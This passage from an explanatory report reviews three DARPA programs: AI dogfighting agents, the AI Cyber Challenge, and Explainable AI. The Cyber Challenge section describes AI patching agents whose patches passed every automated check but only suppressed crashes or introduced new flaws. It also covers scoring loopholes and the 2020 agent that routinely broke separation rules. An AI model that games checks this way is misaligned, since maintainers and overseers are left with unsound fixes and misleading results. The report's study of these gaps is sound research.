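Shield AI, which bought Heron in 2021, describes its targets in *Autonomy for the World*. Its agents had to win more than 90% of fights when attacking and die in fewer than 10% when defending. They also had to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft, or the test crew would call off the fight. That floor was ten times as high as the simulator's hard deck, and the separation was twice that required under ordinary training rules.

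The aircraft also had "safety trips", software limits separate from the agent's training that help keep it within safe flying conditions and away from the ground and other aircraft. These limits allowed the team to experiment quickly. The Air Force Research Laboratory explains that engineers could update an agent and fly it again within hours without raising new airworthiness problems. They reprogrammed the agents almost daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of code over the 21 flights. They could also switch between versions of an agent in the air.

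Pilots' complaints contributed to these changes. Early in the live tests, pilots found Shield AI's agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target, which the engineers added to its training. Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately, though the company has an interest in reporting good results.

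The dogfights took place in September 2023. The agents started with defensive maneuvers, moved on to attacks and ended with nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. The test still included the head-on passes that had caused the trouble in 2020, but with much more distance between the aircraft.

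DARPA refused to reveal who won the dogfights, citing national security. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that officials did say that no training rules were violated. In 2020, by contrast, the headline had been the combat score.

This is good evidence that the correction worked in these flights, but weaker evidence about what the agents would do later. If the claim covers all 21 flights, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the violation rate of about one flight in seven. Counting individual fights would give a tighter limit, but the software changed so often that the team never tested one fixed agent for long. The clean record was also the combined result of the agent, the safety trips and the two pilots. How often the safety trips activated would show how much of the good behavior the agents had learned.

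### Two meanings of trust

People in the program used the word "trust" to mean either pilots' confidence in the agent or the behavior of the aircraft itself. Javorsek said in 2020 that he would count the trials as a success if they had convinced even a couple of pilots that the agent was making smart decisions. Colonel James Valpiani, who led the Test Pilot School during the live dogfights, used the word for an agent's ability to achieve its objectives while obeying the established safety and ethical norms of flying.

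ACE researchers studied the first kind directly, partly by tracking where pilots looked. SoarTech, a company that had also competed in the trials, worked with the University of Iowa and others on a model of pilots' trust. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* describes the next step as matching that trust to what the algorithms could do. Asking pilots how much they trust the automation may not be enough. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) notes that it is still unclear how closely the trust people report matches their use of automation.

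The 2020 final shows that a pilot can come to trust an agent that breaks the rules. After his five losses, Banger acknowledged that he trusted the AI's fine control and its ability to score kills, although it had routinely broken the separation rule. The X-62A's clean record does not show that pilots would rely on the agents to the right degree, without ignoring a good one or failing to watch a bad one.

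### Where the work stands in 2026

DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying an F-16 converted from a standard fleet aircraft at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. ACE performers had built the equipment, which lets a pilot change between human and AI control with one switch, without changing the jet's core software. The aircraft is one of several in the VENOM project. By September, within-visual-range mock dogfights had become routine, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*.

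DARPA's next program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, will use these aircraft to work on combat among several aircraft beyond visual range. This removes the most favorable assumption of the 2020 trials, that an agent knows exactly where its opponent is. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listed the lack of real-world sensors and of uncooperative opponents among the X-62A's main limits.

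Tests in April 2026 dealt with part of this. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that agents used live data from an infrared sensor to complete 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights. An intercept is still easier than a fight against someone trying to escape or shoot back. In parallel tests, engineers tried improved safety rules to stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its users (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that mathematical safety guardrails passed all 14 test points on the X-62A in September 2024, with a human pilot at the controls.

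Good behavior will probably be harder to score at long range. Judges can check a 500-foot separation rule because they know where both aircraft are. When an agent fires at a distant radar contact, judges may also need to know whether it had good reason to believe the contact was hostile. Valpiani, who managed the new program until July, acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about the trustworthiness of AI in this kind of combat.

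### What has lasted

ACE's results are still in use six years after the trials. The air force is upgrading the X-62A and flying the VENOM aircraft with equipment from the program, and the company that absorbed Heron has continued to develop AI pilots.

It is less clear whether any deployed system or standard relies on the work. VENOM is a fleet of test aircraft rather than a deployed system. The air force expects to field more than a thousand drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, and officials say ACE is informing the drones' development. But Valpiani said in 2024 that there was no civil or military route for certifying machine-learning agents to control flight-critical systems.

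There is no evidence yet that ACE has reduced harm in regular service. The standard for comparison is an older F-16 system that takes control when the aircraft is about to crash and the pilot is not responding. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it has saved lives. ACE's closest equivalent is the X-62A's safety trips, which can stop an agent's dangerous maneuver before it causes an accident. So far they have done this only in experiments, with pilots on board as a backup.

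## Automated judging in the AI Cyber Challenge

Software can do much of the judging in a contest about software flaws, because a computer can check whether a repaired program still crashes. DARPA has run two such contests. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, which lasted from 2014 to 2016, teams built machines that detected, exploited and patched flaws without human help. The machines used fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs to see what makes it crash, and symbolic execution, which calculates the inputs that lead to a given part of a program. ForAllSecure's machine, Mayhem, won the final in August 2016.

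The contest used simplified programs that ran on DECREE, an operating system built for it. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the team that won DARPA's next security contest, calls the event a proof of concept on "a contrived computer architecture". The artificial setting made the contest easier to control. But nobody used DECREE for ordinary work, so a machine that did well there still needed much more work before it could protect a hospital's computers.

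### From artificial programs to real ones

The AI Cyber Challenge, or AIxCC, ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real open-source software. DARPA organized it with ARPA-H, a government agency for health research. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, puts the prize fund at $30.5 million. A semifinal in August 2024 cut 42 teams to seven. In the final, each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on large language models. When the scored round opened on June 26, 2025, the teams lost access to their systems, which then ran autonomously for about 143 hours.

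*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final. The researchers, some of whom had competed or worked for the organizers, studied the finalists' code and the competition database. They count 48 scored challenges, drawn from 24 projects of 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. In 16 challenges, a system had 12 hours to search a whole project, and in the other 32, it had six hours to examine a single change to the code.

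The organizers planted flaws in most of these projects. They wrote nearly all of them by hand, using old flaws as inspiration, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data. But the original projects were publicly available, and comparing them with the altered versions would have revealed the changes. AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) therefore banned such comparisons, along with attempts to recognize the organizers' coding style.

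A flaw counted only if an input could crash the software when delivered through a harness, a small program that feeds it test data. Tools called sanitizers widened this definition by stopping the software when it did something forbidden, such as reading memory it wasn't allowed to access. The definition let a computer confirm each discovery by replaying the input, but it excluded many security flaws that may never cause a crash, such as a hospital program showing one patient's records to another patient.

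The organizers corrected some of their own mistakes after the semifinal. There, a system had to demonstrate a flaw itself before it could earn points for fixing it, which put systems that were better at repair than at discovery at a disadvantage. In the final, a system could submit a patch (a change to the source code) without demonstrating the flaw. The organizers also held three unscored rounds so that the teams and the judges could find faults in their own software before the scored round.

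### The scoring formula

Systems could earn points in four ways.

| Submission | Points | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of a flaw | 1 to 2 | An input that reliably crashes the program |
| Patch | 3 to 6 | A code change that removes the flaw and keeps the program working |
| Assessment of a report | 0.5 to 1 | A correct verdict on whether a reported flaw is real |
| Linking of related findings | Up to 7 | Correct matching of a demonstration, a patch and a report |

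The scoring weights reflect how much work each submission would save a developer. A patch earns three times as many points as a demonstration because it solves the problem. A wrong link loses as many points as a correct one earns, since it could send a developer looking in the wrong place.

For the first three types of submission, points fell steadily with time:

*time multiplier = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)*

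An immediate submission earned full points and one at the deadline earned half. Links lost value indirectly, because their points depended partly on those of the demonstration and patch. The organizers then multiplied a system's total for each challenge by

*accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴*

where *r* is the number of accurate submissions divided by the number of accurate and inaccurate ones. At 90% accuracy the penalty is a hundredth of a percent. At 50% it is 6%, and at 40% it is 13%.

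Suppose a system has 12 hours to search a project. After three hours it demonstrates a flaw, for 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points. After six hours it submits a working patch, for 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points. Linking the two correctly earns an additional half of their sum, or about 3.1 points, which brings the total to about 9.4. If the system also submits three useless patches, half of its six submissions are accurate, and its score falls to about 8.8.

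The formula penalized occasional guesses only lightly. If the same system had made no mistakes, one useless patch would lower its score by about 0.04 points, while a successful patch for another flaw would add at least 3. Guessing would raise the expected score if the patch had better than about a 1 in 80 chance of working. After three useless patches, the next guess would need about a 12% chance. The organizers wanted to leave room for experiments, but a volunteer maintainer would find a stream of such guesses much more annoying than the scoring reflects.

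### How the judges tested a patch

A computer first applied the patch and rebuilt the program. It then ran functional tests, which check that the program still does its normal job. Finally, it tried every crashing input that any team or organizer had found for the flaw. A patch would often fail this last step if it stopped only the crash found by the system that wrote it.

The rules penalized some failures more than others. A patch that failed to build, fixed nothing or duplicated another lowered the system's accuracy. A patch that broke a functional test earned nothing but did not lower accuracy, because developers routinely revise their work after a failed test.

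A patch can pass automatic tests without being a sensible repair. The rules banned "Superman defenses" and gave the example of a program that mistakenly releases the same piece of memory twice. Deleting every instruction that releases memory would stop the resulting crash, but the program would gradually use up the computer's memory. The organizers also admitted they could not rule out loopholes in the scoring, and said that exploiting one without fixing flaws would violate the spirit of the contest. DARPA's 2004 race had addressed a similar problem by giving its chief judge power over vehicles that might win without teaching the agency anything.

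The judging was therefore not completely automatic. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the organizers manually validated the submitted patches after the competition.

### Results and disputed totals

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won $4 million with its system, Atlantis. Andrew Carney, the program manager, showed the scores at the award ceremony (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*).

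| Team | Finding | Patching | Assessing reports | Linking | Accurate submissions | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.7 | 171.1 | 6.0 | 136.4 | 91% | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.5 | 101.2 | 1.0 | 65.3 | 89% | 219.4 |
| Theori | 58.1 | 110.3 | 5.0 | 53.6 | 44% | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 54.8 | 77.6 | 6.5 | 28.3 | 54% | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.9 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 95% | 135.9 |
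| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 89% | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 43% | 9.6 |

The accuracy multiplier decided second place. Theori had 227.0 points before penalties and Trail of Bits had 220.0, but Theori lost 16.3 points and finished third, which cost it $1.5 million in prize money. Applying the formula to Theori's overall accuracy would give a lower score, about 205, because the organizers calculated accuracy separately for each challenge and Theori had made most of its mistakes on a few of them.

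Together, the seven systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. At the ceremony, Carney gave the total number of planted flaws as 70. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) originally used that figure too, but an editor's note later corrected it to 63 after a review by the competition administrator. The note gives no reason for the change. The correction raised the share of flaws found from 77% to 86%, and the share patched from 61% to 68%. The systems patched 80% of the flaws they found, but DARPA gives this share as 68%.

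In the semifinal, the systems found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15. The final results were a large improvement, though the challenges and budgets had also changed. A flaw also counts toward the totals if any one system handled it. In the final, Team Atlanta's system alone had 43 accepted demonstrations and 31 accepted patches.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of them in August 2025. Zhang and colleagues list 25, in ten projects, and say that the systems patched 12. Woeste, whose organization handled the reports to the software's maintainers, counts 27 issues that engineers reproduced. The counts probably differ because people were still sorting the crashes after the ceremony, and deciding whether two crashes have the same cause takes some judgment.

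Not all of these crashes were security problems, although a crash was a convenient proxy for one. The developers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warn users to expect errors of any type when it processes a file, so they do not treat such errors as vulnerabilities. Yet four of the 25 flaws on Zhang and colleagues' list are POI running out of memory or overflowing its stack.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task, counting demonstrations, patches, assessments and links. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, which implies roughly 2,360 successes at that average. The accuracy figures in Zhang and colleagues' study imply only about 430 accurate submissions without duplicates. DARPA's average therefore probably includes duplicates, and Lacrosse's system alone submitted more than 1,200 demonstrations of a single flaw. Spreading the same spending over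 430 submissions gives about $830 each, still well below many of the rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws. Neither average includes the cost of the two years of engineering that went into the systems.

### Reliability decided the ranking

Zhang and colleagues tried simpler tools on the same 63 planted flaws to gauge how difficult the challenges were. Ordinary fuzzing on many processors found 34 flaws, 30 of the 40 in C, a language in which memory errors are common, but only four of the 23 in Java. To test patching, they gave a working demonstration of each flaw to a minimal agent called MultiRetrieval and to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. MultiRetrieval correctly patched 31 and Claude Code 33.

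A single basic technique was thus enough to find about half of the flaws. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied these techniques would have ranked among the top three. Several finalists with more advanced methods did not manage this because their systems broke down. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but their scores stopped rising partway through the week, probably because of Wireshark, a network analysis program whose test files took up about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. The team 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for finding flaws, but it lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in its submission software.

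Team Atlanta had problems too. Its system silently failed on every POI challenge, but it continued to score in all seven phases of the final. Its variety of methods helped. The system ran several independent methods of finding flaws and eight different patching agents, so it did not depend on any single approach.

The final scores are therefore weak evidence of which team had the best repair method. They are arguably still a good basis for awarding prizes, since a software company also has no use for a tool that fills its disk and stops. But a researcher who wants to know which techniques to build on needs separate tests like those Zhang and colleagues ran.

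In those tests, six of the systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. Most of these flaws involved a recent change to the code, which a language model could read to work out what might go wrong. Language models also helped when the input had to follow a complicated format that random changes would almost always break.

### Patches that passed every check

Automatic checks overstated how well the two patching agents performed. Claude Code's patches for 53 flaws passed every automatic check, meaning that the program built, the known crashes stopped and the functional tests succeeded. Two security experts reviewed these patches and rejected those for 20 of the flaws, or 38%. They rejected MultiRetrieval's patches for 26 of 57 flaws, or 46%.

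| Agent | Flaws patched according to the automatic checks | Flaws patched according to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 of 63 (84%) | 33 of 63 (52%) |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 of 63 (90%) | 31 of 63 (49%) |

Many of the rejected patches stopped the crash without removing its cause. For example, an agent might limit how many times an infinite loop could repeat. Other patches changed what the program did. One patch to an image library produced the wrong colors along the edges of pictures, which no functional test checked for. Another replaced the original flaw with a new one by stopping a program from releasing some of its memory.

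The review is valuable because it measures the gap between a proxy and the goal it stands for. The goal was a patch that a maintainer could safely accept, one that removes the cause of the flaw and leaves everything else working. No computer can check that directly for ordinary software, so the contest relied on builds, crashing inputs and tests. Since the experts examined patches that had already passed, their results estimate how often the proxy gives the wrong answer:

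*P(bad patch | patch passed every check) ≈ 20/53 ≈ 38%*

Few challenge problems provide an independent measure of how entrants would perform outside the competition. After the 2007 Urban Challenge, DARPA knew which vehicles had finished the course, but it had no such measure of how they would do in ordinary traffic.

With so few patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 51% for Claude Code and from 33% to 59% for MultiRetrieval, so the data do not show which agent makes fewer mistakes of this type. Experts can also miss a bad patch or reject a good one. Still, the gap between the automated checks and the experts' judgments is far too large to be due to sampling alone, and Goodhart's law suggests that it would grow if developers trained agents to pass these checks.

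The figures of 38% and 46% are for the two simpler agents. Zhang and colleagues put the comparable rate for the two highest-scoring finalists at 16–21%, based on their patch accuracy in the contest. However, the contest rules also counted duplicates and patches that failed to build as inaccurate, so the two sets of figures do not measure quite the same thing, and the finalists' advantage is uncertain.

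Several finalists had added their own checks, such as testing each patch against many crashing inputs or asking a language model to look for side effects. Shellphish fuzzed the repaired program for five minutes before submitting a patch, and all 11 of its counted patches were accurate. That is encouraging, but a system that got nearly a quarter of its patches wrong would still have about a 5% chance of getting 11 right in a row.

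Better checks can narrow the gap, and a mathematical proof could narrow it further where someone has specified exactly what the program should do. Human review is harder to scale. Claude Code's patches cost about $120 in model use, but reviewing them took a person-week.

### Use since the contest

DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software. Four were available on the day of the results, and the public AIxCC archive now holds all seven and the scoring software. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, 2026) reports that all seven were at first largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. The finalists had designed them for large cloud clusters and budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, whereas a volunteer maintainer may have one computer and no budget.

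OSS-CRS is an attempt to solve this problem with a common framework for running such systems. In April 2026, Diecks (2026) announced in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that it had joined the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group within the Linux Foundation. The group accepted it as a "sandbox" project (Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members*), a category for early-stage work.

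The systems have since found flaws in software outside the contest. Woeste reports that FuzzingBrain, the system that came fourth, found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of them and fixed 36. Team Atlanta used OSS-CRS to find another 25 vulnerabilities, nine of which had fixes, in 16 projects. The team 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 in the Linux kernel and related components, and ten in other programs.

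This is better evidence of reduced harm than the driverless races or the dogfights produced directly, because each fix removes a weakness that an attacker might have found. The amount of harm prevented is unknown, since it depends on which flaws attackers would have found and used. It is also too early to say whether the systems will last. DARPA and ARPA-H set aside a further $1.4 million for teams that integrated their technology into important software, so government money supported some of the early adoption.

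### Have general-purpose models overtaken them?

The finalists' systems depended on general-purpose language models. About 94% of the teams' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, for models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, which are several generations old as of late 2026. The teams' own software determined the prompts, ran the tools and checked the answers.

General-purpose models are now very probably better at writing patches than the 2025 systems. Claude Code was already close when Zhang and colleagues tested it with models from 2025. It correctly patched 33 flaws, compared with 31 accepted patches for Team Atlanta's system in the contest. However, Claude Code had easier conditions, because it received a demonstration of every flaw and did not have to handle dozens of tasks at once. The models available to coding agents have improved greatly since then.

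It is less clear that a general-purpose agent can replace the rest of a purpose-built system. Someone still has to build unfamiliar projects, keep thousands of tests running, recognize duplicates and decide which findings are worth a maintainer's time. A coding agent can do more of this work than it could in 2025, but a purpose-built system can also improve by switching to a newer model. The two types of system are also not entirely distinct, since an AI model wrote more than 90% of FuzzingBrain's code.

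The organizers' scoring software is public, but rerunning the 2025 final would not give a fair comparison of systems. Many details of the planted flaws are also public, and a newer model may have seen them in training. A fair comparison would need new flaws, the same budget for every system, and experts to review the patches that pass.

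## The Explainable AI program and the measurement of explanations

DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence program, or XAI, ran from 2017 to 2021 and sought machine-learning systems that explain their decisions well enough for users to know when to rely on them. Automated judging like that used in the AI Cyber Challenge doesn't work for explanations, because a computer can't check whether a person has understood one. DARPA planned to compare the systems on common test problems, much as it had compared speech recognizers in the 1980s, but in the end it judged how well each team had designed its own experiment.

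### What the 2016 call asked for

In the 2016 briefing to bidders, Gunning described two challenge areas, and in both a good explanation was one that helped someone make their next decision. In data analysis, software would pick out items of interest from large collections of video, images and other data, and an intelligence analyst would decide which ones to pursue and which were false alarms. In autonomy, software would learn to carry out simulated drone missions and then explain its behavior to an operator, who would decide which future missions to give it.

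DARPA expected bidders to take one of three approaches. "Deep explanation" changes a neural network so that it learns features people can recognize. "Interpretable models" have a structure that people can follow. "Model induction" treats a system as a black box and fits a simpler model to its outputs on many inputs.

The call assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Gunning's graph of existing techniques placed deep learning highest for accuracy and lowest for explainability. It placed decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, lowest for accuracy and highest for explainability. Gunning labeled the graph "notional", meaning that it illustrated an idea and did not plot data. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputed the trade-off in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable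 Models Instead* (2019), arguing that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones on structured data with meaningful categories, such as criminal records. Her objection is weaker for images and video, where neural networks were much more accurate than simpler models.

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) reports that DARPA chose 11 teams to build systems. Three worked on the autonomy challenge, five on the data analysis challenge and three on both. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

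### Measuring whether an explanation works

Gunning and Aha insisted on experiments with people, though they acknowledged that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient. The psychology team proposed several measures, each of which can mislead in a different way.

| Measure | What the experimenter records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Users' ratings of how clear and useful an explanation is | A clear explanation may be false |
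| Mental model | How well users describe the system or predict what it will do | A wrong theory can predict well in easy cases |
| Task performance | How well users do a job with the system's help | Users may improve just by copying the system |
| Appropriate trust | Whether users follow good advice and reject bad advice | The test needs enough cases where the system is wrong |

The evaluation plan also called for several versions of each experiment. Some users would work with full explanations, some with partial ones and some with none, while others would use a conventional system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the same system with and without explanations isolates their effect. Comparing it with the conventional system shows whether making a model explainable has reduced its accuracy.

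### How the common problems disappeared

In 2016 Gunning told bidders to avoid "unique, tailored problems for each research project". In the second phase of the original schedule, "comparative evaluations", all the teams were to work on the evaluator's common problems. By 2019 this phase had been renamed "government evaluations", and the developers were to help choose the problems.

DARPA then dropped the common problems altogether. Each team chose its own domain, and the evaluator scored the design of the teams' user studies, according to a 2021 retrospective in *Applied AI Letters* by Gunning, Matt Turek (who later led the program) and two colleagues.

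The variety of the work probably made a common test impractical. In the first phase, one team explained how software recognized activities in cooking videos, while others worked with Atari games, pedestrian detection or a drone simulator. The explanations also differed. A team at Rutgers University chose training examples that would best teach a person what a model had learned, and a team at the Palo Alto Research Center divided a drone's flight path into segments and explained each one. A single test would have favored some of these methods for reasons that had little to do with their quality.

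However, the change created a serious problem for DARPA, which had funded 11 teams to explore different approaches. Without a common task, it could not say which approach produced the best explanations. A well-designed study can show that one team's explanations helped its own users with its own problem, but not that they would have helped more than another team's.

Scoring the studies still encouraged researchers to test explanations with people, which the field badly needed. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability, of which only 128, or 0.7%, reported a study with people. The search may have missed studies that described their participants in unusual terms, and some of the papers may not have been about helping users, but neither is likely to account for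 such a low figure. The XAI teams, by contrast, tested their systems on about 12,700 participants, according to the retrospective.

DARPA also did not get a working version of the computational model of explanation it had requested. The psychology team was supposed to write software that would predict how good and effective an explanation would be, then check those predictions against the second-phase results. By 2019 the schedule listed only a "theoretical" model. The team did describe how explanations affect users and produce methods for measuring those effects.

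Success would have given the program an automatic way to judge explanations, much like the one DARPA later used for software patches. Developers could have tested thousands of explanations by computer and tried only the best on people. Instead, they had to recruit people to test each new explanation. Dropping the common problems probably made success less likely, because results from 11 unrelated tasks are a poor basis for testing a general theory.

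### Four groups and a game about tanks

An experiment at Oregon State University shows how hard it was to name a winner even within a single domain. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge et al., 2019) compared two kinds of explanation for an agent that played a simple strategy game. The agent controlled a tank and had to attack one of four areas of the map each turn. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost them for damage to itself or its allies.

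The agent had learned to estimate the future points it would earn from each action, and it chose the action with the highest total. A single total doesn't reveal why the agent prefers one action to another, so the researchers had it learn six separate estimates that add up to the total:

*Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)*

Here *s* is the state of the game and *a* is an action. Each *Q* on the right is the agent's estimate of the points from one source, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. The first kind of explanation showed these six numbers as bars for each possible attack.

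The second kind was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that matter most to a model. The software changed one property of an object, for example by removing a tank or altering its health by 30%, and measured how much the agent's estimates moved. The more they moved, the brighter the object appeared.

The researchers recruited 124 people at the university who had not studied computer science or AI and divided them into four groups, which saw the reward bars, the saliency maps, both or neither. For each of the same 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw its choice along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions, awarding 25 points for each of four basic ideas, with small adjustments for extra insights and errors.

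Only the group that saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither (*p* = 0.005). The published analysis implies that their average scores differed by about 23 points, while scores within each group typically varied by about 31. The benefit was substantial, but the two groups' scores still overlapped a great deal.

The predictions gave a different picture. No group did best throughout, and nobody seemed to improve with practice.

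| Decisions | Who predicted best | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 9 and 11 | People with no explanation | Those who saw both explanations had too much to consider |
| 4 and 7 | People who saw reward bars | The bars helped show that the agent ignored enemy tanks if it had another enemy to attack |
| 10 and 12 | People who saw both, but no better than guessing | They needed the maps to see how much the agent considered its own health |
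| 2, 5 and 13 | Little need for help | At least three-quarters of people without explanations were right |

At decision 6, one person without an explanation correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Similar reasoning failed at decision 4, where many people expected the agent to attack a weakened enemy tank and 77% of all predictions were wrong. An average over the 14 decisions would not show these opposite effects, and a different selection of decisions could have made a different explanation look best.

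The explanations also took effort to use. People who saw both reward bars and maps ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge et al., 2020), a longer account of the experiment, reports that people who saw reward bars found the explanations significantly more mentally demanding than did those who saw only the maps.

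The reward bars did help some people find a flaw. During training, the agent had occasionally attacked its allies at random to explore, and had lost points for it. It stopped making these attacks after training but still predicted the penalties, even when it attacked an enemy. Eight people noticed this. All of them had seen the bars, though they were only about one in eight of the people who had.

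The team's later work focused on how people use explanations. *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) adapted the after-action review, which the US Army developed in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from exercises. Users predicted what the agent would do, watched what happened, explained it and suggested improvements. They reported an average of 13.2 problems each, compared with 6.3 for people who saw the same explanations without the review. They also found more of the agent's ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports was correct.

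This result comes closer to meeting the third test of lasting progress, because it shows people catching faults they would otherwise have missed. Both groups had the same explanations, so the difference came from the review. The evidence comes from a game, though, and a drone operator would not have time to fill out a questionnaire every few minutes during a mission.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

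Most later research has tested whether explanations help people decide when to take an AI's advice, and the results are mostly disappointing. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) found that the AI's predictions tended to make people more accurate, but adding explanations had no clear further effect. People could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, but the explanations did not make them significantly better at it.

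A larger review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and reached a similar conclusion. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Whether the AI provided explanations made no significant difference.

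Explanations may work only if people can find out when the explanations are misleading. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that few told participants the right answers. In experiments with explanations but no feedback of this kind, the person and AI together performed about 0.3 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they performed about 0.3 standard deviations better, though this estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with no gain. The studies also differed in other ways, and none deliberately varied the feedback.

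A more recent experiment weakens this hopeful reading. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and most also saw its written explanation. The explanations did not make participants more accurate, even though they learned the right answer after every case. Participants who saw explanations followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Twenty test cases may have been too few to learn from, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit from longer practice.

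Simple arithmetic shows why greater reliance says little about understanding. When there are only two possible answers, a person's accuracy is

*accuracy = a × f + (1 − a) × (1 − g)*

Here *a* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, *f* is how often the person follows correct advice and *g* is how often the person follows wrong advice. If the AI is right 70% of the time and an explanation raises both *f* and *g* by five percentage points, the person's accuracy score gains 3.5 points from the cases where the AI is right and loses 1.5 from the others, for a net gain of two. The score rises even though the person catches fewer of the AI's mistakes, which may be the only cases that matter for a safety-critical system.

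In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance (following good advice and overriding bad advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People did not become measurably worse at overriding bad advice, but according to the paper, the results do not justify concluding that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

Showing people the underlying evidence may be more useful. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants overwhelmingly rated the evidence as their most useful source, whether or not the AI's advice was correct. People who said they relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who relied on it less tended to check the evidence. Checking the evidence can reveal an error that a fluent explanation might hide, though these results don't prove that it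 made participants more accurate.

These experiments count against the broader hope behind the XAI program, that an explanation would by itself lead users to trust a system appropriately. Most of them did not use systems from the program, so they do not directly evaluate the work of its 11 teams.

### Saliency maps that barely depend on the model

An explanation can also look convincing without describing the model at all. The simplest saliency map for an image classifier is its gradient:

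*E(x) = ∂S/∂x*

Here *x* is the image and *S* is the model's score for a label such as "bird". The map shows, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. For a toy model with two pixels and the score *S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂*, the map is the pair of weights *(w₁, w₂)*. If training changes the weights, the map changes too.

Gradient maps are often noisy, so researchers have invented ways to make them cleaner. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the resulting maps still depended on the model. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned remained. The plain gradient maps changed, as did those from a method called GradCAM. But two popular methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, kept producing almost the same maps.

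In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images. The network memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels, but on new images it did no better than chance. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned what the digit looked like. The researchers compared these maps to the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without any training. An engineer looking for a fault could see a sensible outline and wrongly conclude that the network was working.

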